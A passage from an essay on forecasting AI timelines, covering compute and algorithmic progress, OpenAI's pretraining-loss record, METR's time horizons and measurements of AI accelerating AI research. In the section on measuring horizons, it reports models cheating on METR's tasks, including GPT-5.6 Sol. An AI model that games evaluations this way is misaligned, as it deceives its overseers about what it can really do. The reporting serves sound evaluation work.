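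Other critics thought the model's complexity hid how few of its inputs mattered. The blogger nostalgebraist called it a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing, would continue. He also complained, almost in passing, that Cotra had based her figure for algorithms on one paper about image recognition, and this turned out to be the more important criticism. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that she had used single values instead of ranges for algorithmic progress and the price of computation. Ranges would have widened the forecast at both ends and might have shown her that algorithmic progress deserved more of her time.

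### Algorithms now matter more than computation

Newer measurements are even further from Cotra's figure. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many AI tests on a common scale and estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the computation needed for a given result halves in less than five months, compared with Cotra's two to three years. If physical computation also keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's data, effective compute grows more than twentyfold a year and closes the ten-billionfold gap in seven and a half years.

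Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in what models can do in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically overestimated the computation it used. Outsiders estimate algorithmic progress by comparing what a model can do with the computation they think went into it. If they overestimated the computation for recent models by more than for older ones, algorithms have improved faster than they calculated.

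### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, before developers train it to follow instructions or reason. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of how well its models predict text. He wants developers to use this measure as a basis for common safety standards.

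The measure is log-perplexity, also known as loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and notes the probability it gives to "chocolate". The tester does this for every piece of a text, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. A lower number means better prediction.

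According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these scores, the models typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses of 13 models for METR, where Cotra now works. All the models were scored on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Improving from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier pace and one year at the later pace. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each further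 cut in loss takes a larger multiple of computation than the last.

The record doesn't show what caused the change. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation, which would help to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better algorithms. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used a small amount of test text. He also raises a concern about tokenisers, the programs that cut text into pieces. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and such a change can affect the score.

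Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from training after pretraining and reasoning. Anyone who had forecast from pretraining alone would have concluded that AI had stalled. This supports Yudkowsky's doubts about steady trends more than Alexander acknowledges.

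The opposite mismatch has appeared in 2026, when loss has broken sharply from its trend but two broader measures of capability, ECI and MCI, have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A model that predicts text much better may therefore not have as large an advantage once every model has room to reason.

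Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If METR's faster line continued, a model at 0.69 would follow one at 0.76 in less than six months. This is Cotra's calculation with a loss score in place of an amount of computation. The requirement is again the weak point, because nobody has shown which score corresponds to human-level AI. When the record came out, Yudkowsky remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

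Forecasts that extrapolate only chips and spending now leave out algorithms, which Kaplan considers the larger source of progress, so they tend to give dates that are too late. Forecasts that include algorithms depend heavily on how fast they improve. Researchers have measured that rate at between 1.7 and six times a year, and it could slow if the easy improvements run out. Algorithmic research also needs computing power for experiments, and Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A chip shortage could therefore slow the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms, while AI that does research could speed up algorithmic progress without new chips. Cotra's 2020 model assumed a fixed rate of algorithmic improvement, so it allowed for neither effect. Newer models such as the AI Futures Model let the growth of effective compute depend on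 how much of the research AI does.

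## Dates worked out from the length of tasks AI can complete

A date calculated from computing power depends on a guess about how much computation human-level AI needs. METR's time horizons avoid that guess because they measure the length of the tasks finished models can complete, in hours of human work. Forecasters extend the trend until it reaches a task length that seems important, such as a working year. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

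### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks that were all scored by a program. The shortest 66 were single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of several files is a shell script. Another 97 took a person between a minute and about 30 hours. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took 9 minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes. The other seven were machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each.

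METR staff timed themselves on the shortest tasks. For most of the others, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience and gave them bonuses for finishing quickly. The human attempts totaled 2,529 hours. Kwa and colleagues defined a task's length as the average time of the people who succeeded at it, and estimated the length of 21 tasks that lacked such times.

They then ran 13 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on the tasks, about eight times each. The longer a task took people, the less often models completed it. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as:

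probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon in the study, at 59 minutes. Its curve crossed 80% at about 15 minutes, so β is about 1. On that curve, it has about an 87% chance of completing a nine-minute task, a 20% chance for a four-hour task and an 11% chance for an eight-hour task.

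Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and drew a straight line through the points. The horizon had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because if the task set were too easy, every model's horizon would be too long but the slope would stay much the same.

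A horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long a model can run unattended. When models complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people.

### From seven months to 3.6

The doubling time depends heavily on how far back the trend line starts. Kwa and colleagues first tested only models from 2023 and 2024, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. They thought this was too little data to support a forecast, so they wrote the one-step tasks to measure models as old as GPT-2, from 2019.

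In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and retested 14 of the models, so METR could compare doubling times on the old and new sets.

| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In both columns, the top row uses the old estimates for the earliest models. New tasks changed some individual results a lot, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowering that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

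The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 is about 110 days, which amounts to tenfold growth in a year. It suggests that the faster pace has continued on longer tasks, but it isn't a sign of further acceleration, because it lies between the January figures for models from 2023 and models from 2024. On the original seven-month trend, the best public horizon would have reached about seven hours by then, instead of 27 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between.

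### Extending the trend to a working year

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 is about a 74-fold increase, or 6.2 doublings. This table gives the dates at both rates, counting from November 2026.

| Horizon | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months, January 2027 | 4 months, March 2027 |
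| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months, autumn 2027 | 18 months, mid-2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months, autumn 2028 | 43 months, mid-2030 |

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Both rates now put it earlier.

If the faster trend holds, by late 2028 a public model will succeed half the time at a software task that would take a skilled newcomer a year, provided the task is self-contained and has a clear goal and an answer that a program can check. Such a model would probably be close to the Automated Coder milestone. The date would not mean that AI could do a year of some other job or do physical work. Nor would it mean that AI could do anything more cheaply than a person, since a horizon does not measure cost. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which also extends METR's trend to 2,000 hours, warns that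 its dates are not forecasts of when products will be replaced.

METR also defines a long task narrowly. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its results, explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. For many people, a year of work is more like that than like one enormous project, so AI might be able to do some jobs long before its time horizon reaches a year.

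If all the horizons are wrong by the same factor, the error only shifts the date, as with errors in the computing requirement. If every horizon were ten times too long, AI would need another 3.3 doublings to reach tasks that take a working year. That would add 12 months at the faster doubling rate and 23 months at the slower one.

### Software tasks with checkable answers

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Reinforcement learning works best in these fields because it needs a clear signal of success. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to use for something like choosing a research direction. METR may therefore be measuring AI where it improves fastest. Epoch AI found that several measures of progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that work whose results are hard to verify may not have sped up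 as much.

Kwa and colleagues looked for this problem by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as needing to coordinate with others in real time. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. Even so, models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but no task scored above 8, and Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

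METR has also applied the method to other fields and found similar exponential trends, but with horizons of very different lengths. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put horizons for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. If a field's horizons are 100 times shorter than software's but grow just as fast, the field is about two years behind software at the current rate.

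Naam argues that the horizon on real work is also growing more slowly, which would be a more serious problem. He estimates that on 1 September 2026 the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR-style tasks. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He found the gap had grown since June.

Part of this gap probably comes from his reliance on general capability scores. METR's own figure of 27 hours in November was for 50% success, and 80% horizons have usually been four to ten times shorter. The gap with OpenAI's figure would then still be large, at about 13 to 34 times.

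Another possible explanation is that some of the employees' requests are impossible. METR confirmed that a person could complete each of its original tasks, but employees may ask a model for things that nobody could do as described. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, no model could reach 80% success overall, and the gap would widen as models improved on METR's tasks. The companies could test this by publishing how many of their tasks were impossible.

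### Success half the time

Few employers would let a worker who failed half of all tasks work unsupervised. The 80% horizon is a stricter standard than the 50% horizon and is much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures from METR's data file.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
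| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon, meaning that it sometimes completed much longer tasks but was not much more reliable on shorter ones.

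METR answers that the two horizons grow at the same rate. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. If the 80% horizon stays five times shorter than the 50% horizon, it will reach a working year about 8 months later at the faster rate, in mid-2029, or about 16 months later at the slower rate, in late 2031.

Some work needs far more reliability than that. With β at 1, the 99% horizon is 1/99 as long as the 50% horizon, which would add another two years at the faster rate and almost four at the slower. METR expects the trend at high reliability to look similar but hasn't measured it, because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

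A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and an AI can be much more reliable on some than on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it always completed could already rely on it for those.

### The human times

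METR has timed few people on long tasks. The enlarged set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but only five have a measured human time. The times for the other 26 are estimates.

The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained METR's own code to fix the same problems. By that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might take someone who knows the code between one and a half and five and a half hours. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

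*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. METR bases those times only on successful human attempts, and accounting for failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate of growth, that would move a forecast by about four months. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

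ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR had, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and horizons would have grown faster than METR reported.

### Why horizons are getting harder to measure

Models have improved faster than METR has been able to write tasks to test them. In a February progress report, METR (2026) said that most of the tasks used to measure the original horizons had taken contractors eight hours or less. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder, so a strong model's result could depend on one or two of them.

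Choices in the analysis also matter more when the best models fail few of the tasks. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its curve fitting that had shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on those of older models.

Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. R&D World reports that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these measurements robust. Other models are affected too. Metavert reports that METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

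Kinniment and colleagues dealt with the shortage in November by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. They found that models usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation, so human performance is no longer much of an upper limit on those tasks. Tasks that need judgement leave more room for improvement but are harder to score, because people may disagree about what counts as success.

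METR will probably have to estimate the length of one-year (2,000-hour) tasks instead of timing people on them, so a measured "one-year horizon" would be partly a guess. A single attempt at such a task would take about four fifths as many hours as all the human attempts in the original study combined. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, the models would also be out of date before the person finished.

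### What horizon would replace a worker

Nobody has shown how long a task AI must be able to complete to replace a worker. *The Customer Is the Builder* calculates dates for tasks of a day, a week, a month and a year. A working year is eight doublings beyond an eight-hour day, so choosing a year instead of a day delays the date by 29 months at the faster doubling rate and 56 months at the slower one. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026 without making programmers obsolete.

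METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't automate all jobs. Its tasks suit someone with no background knowledge of the project, they come from a few fields, and they leave out the colleagues and vague goals that most jobs involve. A longer horizon would help mainly with background knowledge. A new employee who spends a year on a project learns a great deal about it, and a model that completed the same project would have to as well. This is a good reason to choose a year-long horizon over a day-long one, but it doesn't address the other two problems.

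Task length may also be a poor guide to which paid jobs AI can do. METR's January note mentions an OpenAI test on paid software jobs in which models' success rate was unrelated to pay. Better-paid jobs should generally take longer, so models should fail at them more often, and METR's researcher didn't know why they hadn't.

### Whether the trend will last

The trend could slow. *METR Time Horizons*, written soon after the January update, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation, because developers can't keep raising that share quickly once it is large. The 3.6-month doubling time in November still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then.

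Claims that the doubling time has changed call for caution when they rely on one year of releases, because estimates for the same year can differ widely. Kwa and colleagues got about 104 days from the 2024 models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

A deeper objection is that doubling the task length may not always represent the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale with equal steps, like degrees Celsius, so whether progress looks exponential depends on what is measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and, in a related distinction, estimates how difficult each task is for AI separately from how long it takes a person. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour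 tasks might require different improvements than going from 1,000 hours to 2,000. The extrapolation can still hold, since it only needs each doubling to keep taking about the same time. That has been roughly true for tasks between a few seconds and a day, but there is no evidence yet for tasks of several months.

The trend could also speed up. If AI became at least as good as skilled people at work of every length, its horizon on tasks those people can reliably do would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the horizon would at some point have to grow faster than exponentially. AI that helped build its successors might also speed up the trend. METR fitted a faster-than-exponential curve to models released up to March 2025, but it matched the data less well than an exponential did. Growth has been faster since 2024, but the timing fits a single jump when reasoning models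 arrived better than it fits a steady acceleration.

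## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Anyone who extends a trend in time horizons or effective compute assumes that researchers will keep improving AI at the pace of the past few years. If AI does a growing share of their work, future progress will be faster than past progress. If AI has doubled the pace and it then holds steady, a milestone that was eight years away at the old pace is four years away. If the speed-up instead doubles every year from there, the milestone is less than two years away.

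Forecasters can easily count the speed-up from AI twice. Developers already had help from AI when they built the models behind METR's 3.6-month doubling time, so the trend may include part of the speed-up. The forecast date moves earlier than the trend implies only if AI helps more in future than it did then.

### Why faster coding need not mean faster progress

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Research also takes ideas, experiments and judgement, so a company can write code much faster without finding improvements much faster. Overall progress, meaning how quickly the company's models get better, depends on chips as well as research.

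Suppose a project takes ten days, five of them for coding and five for everything else. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the five days of coding shrink to half a day and the project takes five and a half days. That is a gain of 1.8 times. Even if the coding took no time at all, the gain would only be twofold. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

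| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |

Making half the work ten times as fast gains no more than making 90% of it twice as fast.

Overall progress speeds up even less than research does. If better algorithms and extra chips each supply half the growth in effective compute, making research 1.8 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.4 times as fast.

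Thomas Kwa of METR used similar reasoning to interpret Anthropic's published figures on its code output in the second quarter of 2026, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If non-coding work took half the time and were a strict bottleneck, engineers who wrote only useful code could at most double their output. A company whose output has grown much more than that has either avoided the bottleneck or is writing less valuable code. The discussion of Kwa's post illustrates the latter with a team that tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

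### METR's trials with programmers

The only randomised trials on this question concern coding. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers work on their own open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks of an hour or two each, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers thought it was saving them roughly a fifth of their time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

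METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, look better for AI:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

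The last two rows correspond to speed-ups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times, and neither interval rules out a slowdown. METR thinks both figures are probably too low because of who took part and what they worked on. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

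*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to estimate how much developers affected the result by holding back some tasks. METR's data give an overall speed-up of about 6%, and the reanalysis finds effects between 5% and 25% depending on the tasks and developers. Giving more weight to the kinds of work that developers probably held back raises the overall estimate to about 20%, under assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. This correction can only use submitted tasks, so it could still be far too small if the biggest gains were on tasks that nobody submitted.

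The first trial may have had the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back large open-ended tasks and ones that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. The participant thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later. More than a year has passed and models have improved a great deal, so the 19% slowdown is poor evidence about today's tools. It still shows that skilled people can badly misjudge how AI affects their own speed.

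### What staff report about themselves

Anthropic has asked its employees how much AI speeds them up. Their average answer rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in the seven months to April 2026. Forecasters have extrapolated from figures like these to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little information about the level of risk. Its objections included the small sample, the wording and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Fewer than 20 people answered each of the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while the figures for Mythos came from a poll of 130 people on Slack. Some of the rise could come from a change in who answered.

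METR's own survey suggests that estimates also depend on which question is asked. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly need one. Value is more relevant to forecasts because it concerns how much a person contributes to progress.

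Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of METR's value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. The sample is also unlikely to be typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

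The rise in reported speed-ups is probably more informative than their level. In the first trial, developers thought tasks took about 0.8 times as long with AI when they took 1.2 times as long, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's employees exaggerated by the same factor in April, their fourfold speed-up would be about 2.7. If they had exaggerated by that factor all along, the growth in their answers would still be real. Exaggeration could explain the whole rise only if it had more than tripled in seven months. Some increase is plausible, because people do more of a kind of work when it takes less effort, but a tripling is harder to believe.

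### Counting agents' work at OpenAI

OpenAI measures its AI agents' activity as well as asking researchers about them. In September, *OpenAI's Research acceleration (2026)* put agents' total running time at 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked. The ratio does not mean that OpenAI gets 3.1 times as much research done, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, since an agent can run all night without producing anything useful.

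The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had more computing power by then, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents. Agents also seem to have helped with smaller bottlenecks. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning, by contrast, made up very little of what agents wrote.

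In November, a second OpenAI report with the same title estimated that agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

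These figures come from real work, which makes them more relevant than a benchmark, but they are hard to compare over time because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. Researchers may assign harder tasks as they come to trust agents more, in which case the success rate would understate the improvement. They may also learn which tasks agents are good at, which would cause the rate to overstate it.

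Success at individual tasks also doesn't necessarily make research much faster. If the two-to-four-hour tasks were typical of all of a researcher's work, and checking the agents' work took no time, handing over 46% of the work would make the researcher less than 1.9 times as productive. But checking does take time, and longer tasks need more supervision. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

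### Progress at Anthropic as a whole

*METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026 (2026)* gives the most direct estimate of overall progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on test scores, training computation, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models and could redact confidential information.

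METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

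Including models from all developers brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a larger part when it began in late 2025. If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was.

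Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. He still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

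Doubling the overall rate of progress would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate, which she did not help produce. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress and the growth in chips stays the same, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

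Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, and that more of one can partly make up for less of the other. The pace of research then rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to get through work four to nine times as fast to make research go two to three times as fast. She raises the requirement to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic employees informally report a speedup of about twelve times in their work.

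The agreement is fragile, because squaring magnifies any error. Starting from METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the same steps give a labour speed-up of about three before the allowance for harder ideas. The result also depends on how far labour can replace experiments. If researchers still had to run every experiment, and experiments took half the time, even infinitely fast labour would only double the pace of research. Cotra assumes that labour can replace some experiments, since more of it lets researchers design experiments carefully and catch mistakes before they waste a training run. Nobody has measured how much computing power this saves.

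Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. The company wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. *METR's Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026)* finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

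In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's assessment as support for what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI building better AI. He calls a forecast of full RSI in less than a year a "naive extrapolation" and says that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear.

### Google DeepMind and the disagreement between laboratories

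*Google's Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report (2026)*, published in October, by contrast found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed its new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

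A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps human scientists design, train and debug its successors.

The two statements can both be true. If improvements get harder to find each year, a laboratory needs more and more research effort just to keep its index rising steadily. AI may have supplied that extra effort, which would make it a major factor in Google's progress without making that progress faster than before. The statements also differ in purpose, since the safety report was assessing acceleration as a risk, while the executive was explaining a busy release schedule and presented it as an achievement.

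The gap between the companies is partly due to their measuring different things. Agents' running time at OpenAI could triple while an index like Google's stayed on trend. Differences in where progress comes from could explain more of the gap. Suppose AI makes research 1.8 times as fast at two laboratories. If half of one laboratory's progress comes from algorithms, its overall pace rises by a factor of 1.4. If only a quarter of the other's does, because it is adding chips faster, its pace rises by a factor of 1.2, which would be easy to miss in a noisy index. METR's alternative estimates for Anthropic go as low as 1.1, so the real difference between Anthropic and Google may be smaller than their headline results suggest.

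The difference between companies may also be real. Staff at each company use their own newest models, some of them unreleased, and Anthropic's may be more useful for research. A laboratory where people must approve nearly every change will gain less from the same model than one that lets agents work without such approval.

A randomised trial inside a laboratory would help to separate these explanations. METR has considered a design in which each person uses AI for all tasks or for none, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks. It expects this design to worsen selection bias, because the developers who rely on AI most would be the least willing to take part and risk losing it.

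## Models that date the automation of AI research

The AI Futures Project tries to calculate how much AI will speed up its own development. Its models simulate a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and they estimate a date for each milestone. The group has replaced or revised its model several times since April 2025. Its main forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and more recently Brendan Halstead, have also changed their dates, sometimes because of news about AI and sometimes because the model had changed.

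### The model behind *AI 2027*

The dates in the *AI 2027* scenario originally came from judgment rather than a model. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call the scenario their best guess, informed by trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI, where Kokotajlo used to work. They published a timelines model as a supplement, and it was a large part of why Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. According to Astral Codex Ten, they kept the scenario in 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying.

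The AI 2027 timeline model predicted the arrival of the "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder (AC). The fullest explanation of how the model worked is in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), in which titotal, a computational physicist, went through the code.

One of its two methods extended METR's time horizons. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. The model started in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes, doubled it every 4.5 months, and calculated when it would reach the chosen length. It then added a few months for the AI to become cheap, and shortened the total to account for AI speeding up research in the meantime. The forecasters ran the model many times with random inputs to get a spread of dates.

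They preferred their other method. It started from the date when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and added time for each remaining gap between those problems and an engineer's real work.

#### A curve that reaches infinity

titotal's main objection concerned how the horizon grew. The forecasters put roughly 40% of their probability on steady doubling and another 40% on a curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then:

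time for n doublings = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

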